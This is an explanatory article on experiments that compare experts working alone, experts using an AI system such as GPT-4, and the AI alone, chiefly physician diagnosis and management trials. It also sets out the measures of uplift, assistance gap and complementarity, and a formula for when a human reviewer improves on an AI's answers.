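# When an AI system alone outperforms experts working with the same AI

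## What a trial compares: the expert, the AI, and the two together

In several experiments, an AI system working alone has scored higher than people who had the same system to help them. In the best-known one, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*) gave 50 doctors in the United States difficult diagnostic cases and let half of them use a chatbot running OpenAI's GPT-4. The median score was 76% for the doctors with the chatbot, 74% for those without it and 92% for GPT-4 alone.

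GPT-4 is a large language model: a machine-learning system, trained on a very large body of text, that produces humanlike responses to written language.

### The three arms

An experiment that can detect this result has three arms, or conditions, whose scores the researchers compare. People in the unaided arm do the task without the AI, usually with their ordinary work resources, such as a search engine or reference books. People in the assisted arm may consult the AI or see its output while they do the task. In the AI-alone arm, the AI does the task and nobody changes its answers. All three arms must use the same tasks and scoring rules, or their scores can't be meaningfully compared.

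Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend these three conditions as the minimum for any study of whether AI makes people more capable of causing harm. They want the unaided group to keep its search engines and documentation, because removing them would lower the baseline and make the AI look more useful than it is. They include the AI-alone score because an assisted person may just be passing on the model's answer, which the other two scores cannot reveal.

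Most such experiments are randomised trials, which assign access to the AI by chance. The groups with and without access are then alike on average in skill, experience and motivation, so researchers can attribute a difference in scores to that access. But some people with access don't use the AI. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) found this among generalist physicians offered a chatbot. The assisted score then averages over users and non-users.

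The AI-alone arm has no participants to randomise. Its score comes from one model given one set of instructions, and changing the instructions can change the score. Wu and colleagues found that a prompt asking for complete recommendations raised the scores of general-purpose models and lowered those of specialised clinical tools. Getting the best answer a model can give is called elicitation, and any gap between a person and an AI depends partly on how well the researchers did it.

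### Uplift, assistance gap and complementarity

Uplift is the assisted score minus the unaided score. The assistance gap is the AI-alone score minus the assisted score, so it is positive when people using the AI do worse than the AI alone. Complementarity means that the assisted arm scores higher than both other arms.

Suppose experts score 60 without the AI and 70 with it, and the AI alone scores 80. Uplift is 70 minus 60, or 10 points, and the assistance gap is 80 minus 70, also 10 points. The AI helps the experts, who score higher with it than without it, but the experts also hold the AI back, because it scores higher alone than they do with it. Uplift and the assistance gap always add up to the AI's lead over unaided experts, which is 20 points here. Uplift is the part of that lead that experts gain by using the AI.

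In Wu and colleagues' trial, 101 physicians each wrote management plans for six cases, two with conventional resources, two with a chat interface to OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked. Physicians with the chatbot scored higher than physicians without AI, but lower than leading models working alone.

Complementarity occurs on some tasks. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment that used the same interface, participant pool and AI accuracy on several tasks. When the task was spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, people with the AI 69% and the AI alone 73%, so the uplift was 14 points and the assistance gap was 4. When the task was classifying images of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, people with the AI 90% and the AI alone 73%. The uplift was 9 points, and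 the assistance gap was minus 17 because people with the AI outperformed the AI alone.

A negative gap does not guarantee complementarity. If the people classifying birds had scored 78% with the AI, they would have beaten the AI but done worse than they did without it. The assisted arm must beat both the expert alone and the AI alone, and otherwise the result is a complementarity failure. In the trials that prompted the debate, the AI alone usually outperforms the expert alone.

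The literature has several names for the same ideas. The 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues calls positive uplift "human augmentation" and complementarity "human-AI synergy". *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) speaks of "complementary team performance". Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, write the definition as two inequalities. If X is the true answer, H the person's own judgement, A the AI's and F the final decision, synergy requires

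Pr(F = X) > Pr(A = X) and Pr(F = X) > Pr(H = X).

"Uplift" is the least settled of these terms. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research organisation RAND applies it to any increase in human performance from AI access, the UK's AI Safety Institute ties it to harmful tasks, and OpenAI has used it for differences between model versions. Some researchers also use ratios where others use differences. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues define an uplift ratio, which is the assisted score divided by the unaided score, and a synergy ratio, which is the assisted score divided by the better of the unaided score and the AI's score alone. In the invented example, these are about 1.17 and 0.875, and a synergy ratio below 1 means that complementarity has failed. The uplift ratio becomes infinite when unaided people score zero, which the researchers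 treat as a warning that the AI has given someone an ability they completely lacked.

Which comparison matters depends on what an organisation is free to do. Where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation, the relevant measure is uplift, the team's gain over the expert alone, because nobody can choose to use the AI alone. The 2024 meta-analysis argues that where automation is possible, most people who praise human-AI teams assume the team beats both the expert and the AI alone, because otherwise they would just use the better of the two.

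On average, a person working with AI does better than a person alone, but worse than whichever of the two does better alone. A meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, found this across 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, most of them with AI that did not generate text or images. The differences were 0.64 and −0.23 in Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis on newer experiments with generative AI and found the same pattern (g = 0.53 and −0.35).

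The second of those figures rests on much less evidence than the first. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons in *AutoAnalysis* included the AI alone, and the experiments that included it may differ from those that did not. Results also varied widely between experiments. AI agents searched for and selected the papers and extracted the data. Humans audited 30 papers at each stage, which the paper calls a sanity check.

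### Reading the scores

A trial with a few dozen participants gives only an estimate of the true difference, so researchers report a confidence interval, a range of values that fit the data reasonably well. If they ran the same trial many times, about 95% of the 95% intervals they calculated would contain the true value. The physicians' 2-point uplift had an interval from −4 to 8 points, so the data fit a small loss as well as a moderate gain.

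Many tasks need a finer measure than the share of right answers. One example is alert triage in a security operations centre, the team that watches an organisation's computers and networks for signs of attack. The team's software raises far more alerts than there are attacks, and analysts spend much of their time deciding which alerts are real and which need action first.

Suppose an analyst checks 200 suspicious emails, 20 of which are phishing (fraudulent messages that try to steal passwords or install malicious software). The analyst flags 25 emails, and 15 of those are phishing.

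- Precision is the share of flagged items that are truly bad: 15 out of 25, or 60%.
- Recall is the share of bad items that the analyst flagged: 15 out of 20, or 75%.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which comes to about 0.67.

The analyst judged 185 of the 200 emails correctly, for an accuracy of 92.5%. An analyst who flagged nothing would be 90% accurate but catch no attacks, for an F1 of zero. Flagging everything would give perfect recall but only 10% precision, for an F1 of about 0.18. F1 treats missed attacks and false alarms as equally important, which they seldom are. Wu and colleagues scored their physicians with a version of F1 that gives more weight to errors that could do a patient more harm.

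### Results that resemble a complementarity failure

Three other findings often pass for the one described here. Invented scores show how they differ.

| Result | Unaided | Assisted | AI alone | Uplift | Assistance gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complementarity | 60 | 85 | 80 | 25 | −5 |
| Uplift with complementarity failure | 60 | 70 | 80 | 10 | 10 |
| AI beats unaided people | 60 | not measured | 80 | unknown | unknown |
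| No uplift, strong AI | 60 | 60 | 80 | 0 | 20 |
| No uplift, AI no better than people | 60 | 60 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Harm | 60 | 50 | 55 | −10 | 5 |

Many studies test only whether AI outperforms unaided professionals. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026), for example, compares eight physicians with a clinical AI system and four general-purpose models on simulated primary-care consultations in Polish. This design can rank the physicians and the AI systems, but because no physicians used AI, it can't show whether physicians with AI would have matched or beaten the models.

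**AI assistance brings no uplift.** Here the assisted and unaided groups score about the same. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026; CBRN means chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) lists several such results. In one, 15 groups playing biological attackers used either the web alone or the web and a language model, and their results did not differ significantly. Without an AI-alone score, we cannot tell whether the model had nothing to add or had good answers that the participants never asked for or did not accept. The table's two "no uplift" rows show these two cases and differ only in the fourth column.

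A non-significant difference is weak evidence that the difference is small. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues ask researchers to run an equivalence test before claiming that a model gives no meaningful help. This test checks whether the effect lies within limits fixed in advance.

**AI assistance does harm** when people do worse with the AI than without it. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews medical studies in which readers of scans became much less accurate when the AI's suggestion was wrong or the AI had missed a cancer. He rates this evidence as limited because it comes from single studies or weak designs. AI assistance can also make people less accurate on the cases the AI gets wrong while making them more accurate overall. In the experiments reported in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, the AI's explanations raised the team's accuracy when the AI was right and lowered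 it when the AI was wrong, and the net gain was minimal.

Sánchez also describes a slower harm. In one before-and-after study, doctors working without AI had a detection rate for precancerous bowel growths of 28.4% before AI became routine and 22.4% afterward. If that effect is real, it would also distort later trials, because AI would seem to help more when compared with doctors whose unaided performance had declined.

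No uplift and harm both entail complementarity failure, since assisted experts who do not beat unaided experts cannot beat the better of the unaided experts and the AI alone. Complementarity failure can also occur with uplift, as it does in the average experiment in both meta-analyses. The physician trial is unusual in having almost no uplift and a large gap. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to treat harm separately. In its model, harm occurs when the AI is weak and misuse of its advice outweighs the advice's limited value. When the AI is very strong, the person may gain a good deal from the advice, but leaving the person out gives the best result.

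### Why the comparison matters for security

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish safety frameworks with thresholds for dangerous capabilities, which they often define by uplift, or how much the model helps an attacker. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one that sets its cyberattack threshold at "material uplift", beyond what public tools offer, for a moderately skilled person looking for new and valuable software vulnerabilities. The uplift studies the paper describes have two arms, people with the model and people without it.

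How dangerous such a model is also depends on how much it helps the people defending the same systems. Assessments therefore need a figure for this defensive uplift, and have to assume one where nobody has measured it. Assuming that defenders will perform as well as the model does alone, a form of what may be called defender credit, can overstate their gain. If security analysts score 60 unaided and 70 with a model that scores 80 alone, the assumption puts their gain at 20 points instead of 10.

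## Physicians with a chatbot against the chatbot alone

The physician trial that started the debate ran from 29 November to 29 December 2023. Goh and colleagues recruited 50 doctors through email lists at Stanford University, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston and the University of Virginia. The group included 26 attendings, who have finished their training, and 24 residents, who are still in training. Forty-four of the 50 worked in internal medicine.

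Twenty-five doctors, chosen at random, could use GPT-4 through OpenAI's paid ChatGPT Plus service as well as their ordinary resources, such as Google and the medical reference UpToDate. The other 25 had only the ordinary resources and were told not to use any language model.

### The diagnosis trial

Each doctor had an hour to work through up to six vignettes, which are written summaries of a real patient's history, physical examination and test results. The researchers chose the six from 105 cases that an earlier team had used to test diagnostic software. The cases have never been public, so they should not have been in GPT-4's training data.

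For each case, the doctor filled in a grid with the three most likely diagnoses, the findings for and against each one, a final diagnosis, and up to three next steps, such as tests. Two physicians then scored the grid using a rubric that listed acceptable answers and their points. A plausible diagnosis earned 1 point. The supporting findings, the opposing findings, the final diagnosis and each next step could earn up to 2 points each. The final diagnosis made up only a small part of the score because Goh and colleagues wanted to measure the quality of the reasoning as well as its result.

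The scorers did not know whether a grid came from a doctor with the chatbot, a doctor without it or GPT-4 alone. When their scores differed by more than 10%, they met and tried to agree. Their agreement, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.66, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The doctors completed 244 cases, and those with the chatbot scored 2 points higher (interval −4 to 8), as the previous section reported. Goh and colleagues planned the trial to have more than an 80% chance of detecting an 8-point difference, so it could easily have missed a smaller one.

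Other measures were also inconclusive. The median time per case was 519 seconds with the chatbot and 565 without it. After adjustment, the doctors with the chatbot were 82 seconds faster, with an interval from 195 seconds faster to 31 seconds slower. Their odds of a correct final diagnosis were 1.4 times as high, with an interval from 0.7 to 2.8. Doctors who already used the chatbot more than once a month scored 5 points higher with it, and the rest scored half a point lower, but both intervals include zero.

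Goh and colleagues saved the doctors' conversations with the chatbot. Technical problems destroyed the transcripts of three doctors, but the other 22 had all used the chatbot, so failure to open it does not explain the small uplift. The researchers let each doctor decide how, and how much, to use it, as a hospital would if it simply gave its staff access.

### How GPT-4 produced its score

The research team wrote the prompt for the AI-alone arm, following published prompting advice to give the model details of the task, its context and the instructions. They revised the wording several times. The prompt contained no worked examples (a "zero-shot" prompt). A physician on the team pasted in each vignette with its questions and did not alter the answers. The team ran all six cases three times, in separate sessions, and mixed the 18 answers with the doctors' answers for scoring.

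GPT-4 alone scored an estimated 16 points higher than the doctors with ordinary resources, with an interval from 2 to 30. This interval is more than twice as wide as the one for the doctors' gain from using GPT-4, mainly because the statistical model counted GPT-4 as a single participant that attempted each case three times.

Counting it this way makes sense because one participant's answers resemble each other. A good doctor tends to do well on every case, so 18 answers from one doctor carry less information about doctors in general than 18 answers from 18 doctors. The same applies to repeated answers from one AI with one prompt.

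When planning the trial, Goh and colleagues assumed that scores had a standard deviation of 16.2 points, which gives a variance (the standard deviation squared) of about 262. They also assumed that differences between participants made up 5% to 15% of that variance. At 15%, about 39 of the 262 comes from differences between participants and about 223 from differences among each participant's own answers.

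- For GPT-4, the variance of the average score is 39 + 223/18, or about 52.
- For the 25 doctors with ordinary resources, who completed 119 cases, it is 39/25 + 223/119, or about 3.4.
- The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum, about 7.4 points, which gives an interval of roughly 15 points on either side of the estimate.

The published interval extends 14 points on either side. Even unlimited runs of the same prompt would remove only the 223/18 term, leaving about 13 points on either side. The researchers would have needed several models, or several prompts written by different people, to narrow it much further.

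Goh and colleagues published no confidence interval for the trial's best-known result, the gap between GPT-4 alone and the doctors using it. They wrote that GPT-4 did significantly better than both groups of doctors, but they reported a statistical test only against the group with ordinary resources. The medians for GPT-4 and the doctors using it differ by 16 points (92 minus 76). Another estimate of the gap is 14 points, which is GPT-4's estimated lead over the ordinary-resources group (16 points) minus the estimated improvement from giving doctors GPT-4 (2 points). If the uncertainty is similar to that of the published comparison, the interval around those 14 points would run from about 0 to 28. The assistance gap in this trial is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

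The result is more certain if limited to this model and this prompt. Three-quarters of GPT-4's answers scored 82% or higher, well above the assisted doctors' median.

GPT-4 alone also used instructions that a research team had refined, while the doctors wrote their own questions and received no training in prompting. Goh and colleagues suggest that this may explain part of the difference. Sánchez objects that the trial did not test this explanation or the others, such as doctors dismissing correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression. *From Tool to Teammate*, a later trial, responded to this problem by giving clinicians a redesigned way of working with the AI.

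### The management trial

A second trial from largely the same team, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2025), produced a different pattern. It tested management, which is the choice of treatments, tests and follow-up once a doctor has an idea of what is wrong. Management questions often have several defensible answers. The trial ran from 30 November 2023 to 21 April 2024 with 92 doctors, 46 in each arm. They were slightly more experienced than the doctors in the diagnosis trial, and 24% used language models every week.

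Each doctor had an hour for up to five cases, adapted from a medical podcast series about decisions with no clear right answer. Doctors saw each case in stages, answering questions about one part before seeing the next, and could not go back. For each case, five experts revised a rubric over several rounds until they agreed on it, and they gave points for every answer they thought reasonable.

Doctors with GPT-4 scored 43.0% on average, doctors with ordinary resources scored 35.7%, and GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%. These percentages look low because each rubric listed far more acceptable answers than one person would write down, and a score of 40% is neither a pass nor a fail. Access to GPT-4 almost certainly raised the doctors' scores, by an estimated 6.5 points (interval 2.7 to 10.2). GPT-4 alone scored an estimated 0.9 points higher than the doctors using it (interval −7.2 to 9.0).

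GPT-4 alone scored an estimated 7.3 points higher than unaided doctors in this trial, but the confidence interval ran from −0.7 to 15.4. The difference was therefore not statistically significant, though people sometimes describe the trial as one in which the AI alone beat them. Here too the team wrote the prompt and counted GPT-4 as one participant, this time running each case five times. Doctors' gain from using GPT-4 was smaller than GPT-4's lead, but the evidence for it is stronger because the comparison had 46 doctors on each side.

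The rubrics favored long answers, which is a problem for both the assisted and the AI-alone scores. Doctors gained points for each additional correct answer and lost none for wrong ones. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* (2024), the trial's first public version, warned that doctors with the chatbot might have scored better "merely through verbosity alone".

One case, printed in full in the published paper's supplement, illustrates the concern. A 72-year-old woman develops brief episodes of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes, after gallbladder surgery. One question asks whether to start her on blood thinners and what would influence the decision. The correct decision is worth 2 points, while naming the factors that bear on it, such as her preferences and her scores on standard risk scales, is worth up to 7.

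GPT-4's printed answer to that question names several of the listed factors but gives no recommendation, although the prompt had asked for direct answers to yes-or-no questions. Its answer to the next question mentions the woman's "CKD stage II", a mild form of chronic kidney disease. The case describes no kidney disease, but a rubric with no penalty for errors would not deduct points for the invented diagnosis.

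To address the length problem, Goh and colleagues adjusted the scores for the number of characters in each answer. Every additional 100 characters was associated with 0.3 more points, and the adjustment reduced the uplift from 6.5 points to 3.7, with an interval from 0.7 to 6.7. The doctors with GPT-4 also spent about two minutes longer on each case, and adjusting for time as well reduced the uplift to 3.3. Length may therefore account for about two-fifths of the uplift. It may account for less, because a chatbot that reminds a doctor of more relevant considerations will make the answer both longer and better, and the adjustment removes that benefit too.

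The adjustment for length covered only the two groups of doctors, so the effect of length on GPT-4's own score is unknown. One reviewer who did not know the source of the answers also rated the doctors' responses for possible harm, which the rubric did not measure. The reviewer judged harm highly likely in 4.2% of responses from doctors with GPT-4 and 2.9% of those from doctors without it, and moderately likely in 8.5% and 11.4%, respectively.

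### Why the two trials came out differently

Another three-arm comparison falls between these two. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a commentary in Nature Medicine, tabulates eight studies that compare doctors with AI, but gives a score for doctors using AI in only three of them: the two trials above and a 2025 study by McDuff and colleagues at Google. In that study, 20 internal medicine physicians worked on diagnostic puzzles published in the New England Journal of Medicine, with or without a language model that Google had trained further for the purpose. The score is the share of cases in which the correct diagnosis appeared in a list of ten.

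| Trial | Unaided | Assisted | AI alone | Uplift | Assistance gap | Share of the AI's lead gained by doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis (Goh and colleagues) | 74 | 76 | 92 | 2 | 16 | 11% |
| Diagnostic puzzles (McDuff and colleagues) | 44.4 | 51.7 | 59.1 | 7.3 | 7.4 | 50% |
| Management (Goh and colleagues) | 35.7 | 43.0 | 43.7 | 7.3 | 0.7 | 91% |

The scores are medians in the diagnosis trial and averages in the management trial, so they differ slightly from the adjusted estimates above. The last column is the uplift divided by the AI's lead over unaided doctors. In all three trials the AI alone scored highest, and the doctors who used it scored between the AI and their unaided colleagues.

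Goh and colleagues' two trials differ in how much of GPT-4's lead the doctors gained. The model, the chatbot, the three recruiting institutions and the months were nearly the same, so the difference may come from the task, the way the doctors received the information, the scoring or the support they had. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a review of studies in which clinicians used language models, lists much the same explanations and does not choose between them.

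The management trial also included questions about diagnosis. On those, doctors with GPT-4 gained 12.1 points (interval 3.1 to 21.0), about twice their gain on management questions. GPT-4 can evidently help doctors with diagnostic questions in some formats, as well as with management.

The two trials had different formats, which may have affected how the doctors used the chatbot. In the diagnosis trial, doctors received a complete case and had to commit to three diagnoses. If the chatbot agreed with them it added little, and if it disagreed they had to give up a conclusion to accept its answer. In the management trial, answers were open lists, so doctors could add GPT-4's suggestions without abandoning anything. This explanation would fit the results, but neither trial tested it. The doctors in the management trial also received basic instruction in using the system and live technical support.

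Part of the contrast could be chance. The two uplift estimates, 2 and 6.5 points, differ by 4.5. If the trials are treated as independent, combining their intervals gives a range of about −3 to 12 for that difference, so the trials are compatible with the same true uplift. The assistance gaps, roughly 14 points and 1 point, differ more, but each depends on one AI participant and a handful of cases. The rubrics also use different scales, so points in the two trials are not directly comparable.

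### Newer models on the same cases

GPT-4 is now several generations old, so results from 2023 may be a poor guide to current systems. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) partly addressed this in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* by giving the cases from both trials to o1-preview, which OpenAI released in September 2024, and comparing its scores with the original doctors' scores. Several of these researchers had also worked on Goh and colleagues' trials.

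On the five management cases, o1-preview had a median score of 89%, against 42% for GPT-4, 41% for doctors with GPT-4 and 34% for doctors with ordinary resources. Its estimated lead over the doctors with GPT-4 was 41.9 points, with an interval from 31.8 to 52.0. In the management trial, doctors with GPT-4 therefore nearly tied with GPT-4 alone, but not with o1-preview.

Those 41.9 points are not an assistance gap, because the doctors were not working with o1-preview. They might have scored far higher if they had been. The comparison also had weaker blinding than the original. Two physicians scored o1-preview's answers after the trial was over, so they presumably knew they were reading an AI's work. They used the same rubrics, so the length objection applies at least as strongly.

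On the six diagnosis cases, o1-preview's median score was 97%. It scored 18.6 points higher than the doctors with GPT-4 (interval −2.0 to 39.3) and 4.4 points higher than GPT-4 alone (−19.0 to 27.7), but both intervals include zero. Brodeur and colleagues collected only one answer per case from o1-preview and again treated the AI as a single participant. GPT-4 had already scored close to the maximum, so these six cases can no longer distinguish between strong models.

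The trial by Wu and colleagues addresses the objection most directly. Doctors using the much newer GPT-5.4 again scored between unaided doctors and leading models working alone. The scoring penalised harmful errors, so a long list of suggestions could lose points as well as gain them. The ordering therefore held with a newer model and a stricter rubric, at least on written management cases.

### From vignettes to hospital records

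Goh and colleagues warned against using their results to justify diagnosis by AI without a physician's oversight. Clinicians had selected and summarised the information in every vignette. A doctor with a real patient has to decide what to ask, notice what the patient leaves out, examine the patient and choose tests before there is anything to summarise. In the study, the AI received the results of this work. The doctor read the same text as the chatbot, and so could contribute much less to the partnership than with a real patient.

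Brodeur and colleagues used records from the emergency department at Beth Israel Deaconess. They picked patients at random from those the hospital had admitted to a general medical ward or medical intensive care over two weeks, and used 76 cases in the published analysis. For each case, they took the information available when a nurse first assessed the patient (triage), when an emergency doctor saw the patient, and on admission. They copied it from the electronic record without cleaning it up.

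The OpenAI models o1 and GPT-4o and two attending physicians in internal medicine each proposed up to five diagnoses at each of the three moments. Two other physicians scored each list from 0 to 5 by how close it came to the final diagnosis. The researchers first put every list in a common format, with abbreviations spelled out, so that the style would not reveal the author. When asked to guess whether a human or an AI had written a list, one scorer answered "can't tell" 84% of the time and the other 94%.

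The table gives the share of cases in which each list contained the exact diagnosis or a very close one.

| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Emergency doctor's assessment | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The differences were significant only at triage and at the emergency doctor's assessment. An earlier version of the paper, titled *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024) before "superhuman" was dropped, reported 79 cases and percentages up to three points lower, with the same ranking.

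These results weaken both main objections to the vignette trials. The AI no longer had a tidy summary to work from, and everyone listed at most five diagnoses, so thorough prose could not earn extra points. Adam Rodman, one of the study's senior researchers, said in Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) that the AI "works with the messy real-world data of the emergency department".

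The claim needs qualifying because, although the records were messy, people had already gathered the information in them. The triage data included a nurse's note and a presumptive diagnosis, and the admission data included the hospital doctors' own assessment and plan. By that stage, o1 was partly reading other doctors' conclusions. The comparison was fair because the two physicians read the same material, but it didn't test the work of making a record. The physicians also couldn't speak to or examine the patients.

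Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI and machine learning at the University of Surrey, made a related criticism in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* (2026). A press release had spoken of better "emergency room decisions", but he pointed out that the task was to write a second opinion, not to make decisions in real time or manage patients. Brodeur and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept and note that emergency doctors mostly decide how urgent a case is, where the patient should go and what to do immediately.

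Some newer AI systems gather information themselves. In the studies that *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* tabulates, Tu and colleagues (2025) had an AI and primary care physicians use text chat to interview actors playing patients. The AI's first diagnosis was correct in 78% of cases, against 66% for the physicians. *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* (Liévin and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to treatment over several visits. Raters judged the AI's plan for the first visit appropriate in 95% of cases, against 72% for the physicians' plans. Ferber and colleagues (2026) had an AI work through simulated emergency records on its own. It reached the right diagnosis in 87.8% of cases, against 78.1% for ten physicians.

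These studies are evidence against the claim that an AI can reason only about information that someone else has collected. However, their settings suit the AI, because actors play the patients and the consultations are typed, which is rare in medical practice.

Neither these newer studies nor the emergency-department experiment reports a score for physicians using the model, so they cannot test for complementarity. At triage, o1 was right in 51 of the 76 cases and the better of the two physicians in 42, but the published percentages don't show how far those correct answers overlap. The physician could have been right only in cases that o1 also got right, and so had nothing to add. Or the physician could have been right in all 25 cases that o1 got wrong, and a pair who always chose the better answer would then have been right every time. A real physician using o1 would not always choose the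 better answer, so the pair could also have scored below o1 alone.

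## When a person can improve on an AI's answers

An expert who reviews an AI's answers raises the score by correcting wrong answers and lowers it by changing right answers to wrong ones. Whether the expert outscores the AI depends on how often each happens and on how many errors the AI makes.

### The override condition

Suppose an AI answers a set of questions, and a person then looks at every answer and either keeps it or changes it. Three quantities determine the result:

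- a is the AI's accuracy, the share of its answers that are right.
- d is the share of the AI's wrong answers that the reviewer corrects.
- f is the share of the AI's right answers that the reviewer spoils by replacing them with wrong ones.

After the review, the right answers are those the AI got right and the reviewer left alone, a(1 − f), plus those the AI got wrong and the reviewer corrected, (1 − a)d. Subtracting the AI's own accuracy, a, gives

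assisted accuracy − AI-alone accuracy = (1 − a)d − af.

This is the assistance gap with its sign reversed. It is positive only if

d/f > a/(1 − a).

The right-hand side is the number of right answers the AI gives for each wrong one. An AI that is 80% accurate gives four, so to improve on its answers, the reviewer must be more than four times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. The table shows how this threshold rises with the AI's accuracy. Its last two columns describe a reviewer who corrects half of the AI's errors.

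| AI accuracy | Threshold for d/f | Largest share of right answers the reviewer can spoil without a loss | Gain if the reviewer spoils none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 12.5% | 10 points |
| 90% | 9 | 5.6% | 5 points |
| 95% | 19 | 2.6% | 2.5 points |
| 99% | 99 | 0.5% | 0.5 points |

Suppose an AI is 90% accurate, and a reviewer corrects half of its errors but spoils a tenth of its right answers. Out of 1,000 answers, the AI gets 900 right and 100 wrong. The reviewer corrects 50 and spoils 90, which lowers accuracy to 86%. The reviewer shows real skill, being five times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one, but that ratio would have to exceed nine to improve on the AI, because the AI gives nine right answers for every wrong one.

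Passing the threshold means beating the AI, which amounts to complementarity only if the AI is at least as accurate as the expert.

Experts who always substitute their own answer pass the threshold only if they are more accurate than the AI. Suppose an expert is right 80% of the time, whether or not the AI is right. If that expert replaces every answer, they correct 80% of the AI's errors (d = 0.8) and replace 20% of its correct answers with wrong ones (f = 0.2). The ratio d/f is 4, which equals the threshold for an AI that is also 80% accurate and is below the threshold for a more accurate AI.

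An expert who is less accurate than the AI can still help by changing only some of its answers. Suppose the same expert recognises a fifth of the cases well enough to be right on 98% of them, whether or not the AI is right, and accepts the AI's answer on the rest. The expert then corrects 19.6% of the AI's errors (d = 0.196) and changes 0.4% of its correct answers to wrong ones (f = 0.004), a ratio of 49. If the AI is 95% accurate, the pair reaches 95.6%, a gain of 0.6 points.

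The experiment with hotel reviews and bird images, described earlier, shows both outcomes. The AI was 73% accurate on both tasks, so the threshold was 2.7 for each. People looking at birds scored 17 points higher than the AI, out of a possible 27, so they must have corrected at least 63% of its errors. People looking at hotel reviews scored 4 points lower than the AI, so they must have replaced at least 5% of its right answers with wrong ones.

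### Where the condition needs changing

The formula assumes that every item counts equally, that each answer is either right or wrong, and that the AI answers first. It doesn't depend on why the person or the AI makes mistakes, or on their mistakes being independent.

Errors are seldom equally harmful. If correcting an AI's error has value V and changing a right answer to a wrong one does harm C, the threshold becomes a/(1 − a) multiplied by C/V. Suppose an AI reads scans with 95% accuracy. If its errors are missed cancers and the reviewer's are needless follow-up scans, which are a tenth as bad, the threshold drops from 19 to 1.9. If the AI's errors are the needless scans and the reviewer's are dismissed cancers, it rises to 190. Vaccaro and colleagues argue in their 2024 meta-analysis that including people may be worthwhile for this reason, even where an AI is more accurate on average,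 if they prevent rare but very harmful errors.

Rejecting a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question produces the right one, but when there are many possible answers, a reviewer can replace one wrong answer with another, so d must count only successful corrections. Open-ended work usually earns partial credit, and a reviewer can add to an answer without removing anything, as the doctors in Goh and colleagues' management trial could. For such tasks, the equivalent comparison is between the points the reviewer adds and the points the reviewer removes.

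The third assumption fails whenever people write their own questions to a chatbot. They may get worse answers than in the AI-alone arm, where the researchers wrote the prompt, and so may score below the AI alone without ever rejecting a right answer. The assistance gap in a chatbot trial therefore combines losses from poorly written questions with losses from rejecting right answers.

To separate the two, a study needs to record, for every item, the AI's answer when working alone, the answer it gave the person, and the person's final answer. Average scores for the three arms give only the total difference. Even with complete records, d and f describe one group of reviewers working with one AI. A newer model may make fewer obvious mistakes, so reviewers may catch a smaller share of its errors while the threshold also rises.

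### The broken-leg argument

Psychologists debated the same question decades before language models. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of predicting human behaviour, such as whether a student will do well at university. In clinical prediction, an expert weighs the information and makes a judgement. In statistical prediction, a formula combines a few recorded facts using weights calculated from past cases.

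The formulas usually did at least as well as the experts, and later research supported this. In a 1996 preface, quoted in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl cited a meta-analysis of 136 studies, at most 5% of which favoured the clinicians.

Meehl also described a case where an expert should overrule a formula. Suppose it predicts, from a professor's habits, that he will almost certainly go to the cinema tonight. Someone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction, because the injury will keep him at home. The formula doesn't account for broken legs because they are too rare to have affected the data behind it.

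An expert who overrides the formula only for broken legs has a very high d/f. They correct some errors and spoil almost no right answers, so they can improve on even a very accurate formula. But the gain is small because broken legs are rare. If such facts make the formula wrong in one case out of 200, spotting them all adds half a percentage point to accuracy.

In *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment*, Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1989) reviewed what happened when clinicians could see a formula's output and depart from it. Like a modern AI trial, one study they discussed compared clinicians alone, a statistical rule alone, and clinicians who could see the rule's output. The task was to detect progressive brain dysfunction from intelligence-test results. The rule alone was right in 83% of new cases.

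| Clinicians | Without the rule | With the rule | Rule alone | Uplift | Assistance gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 63% | 68% | 83% | 5 | 15 |
| Experienced | 58% | 75% | 83% | 17 | 8 |

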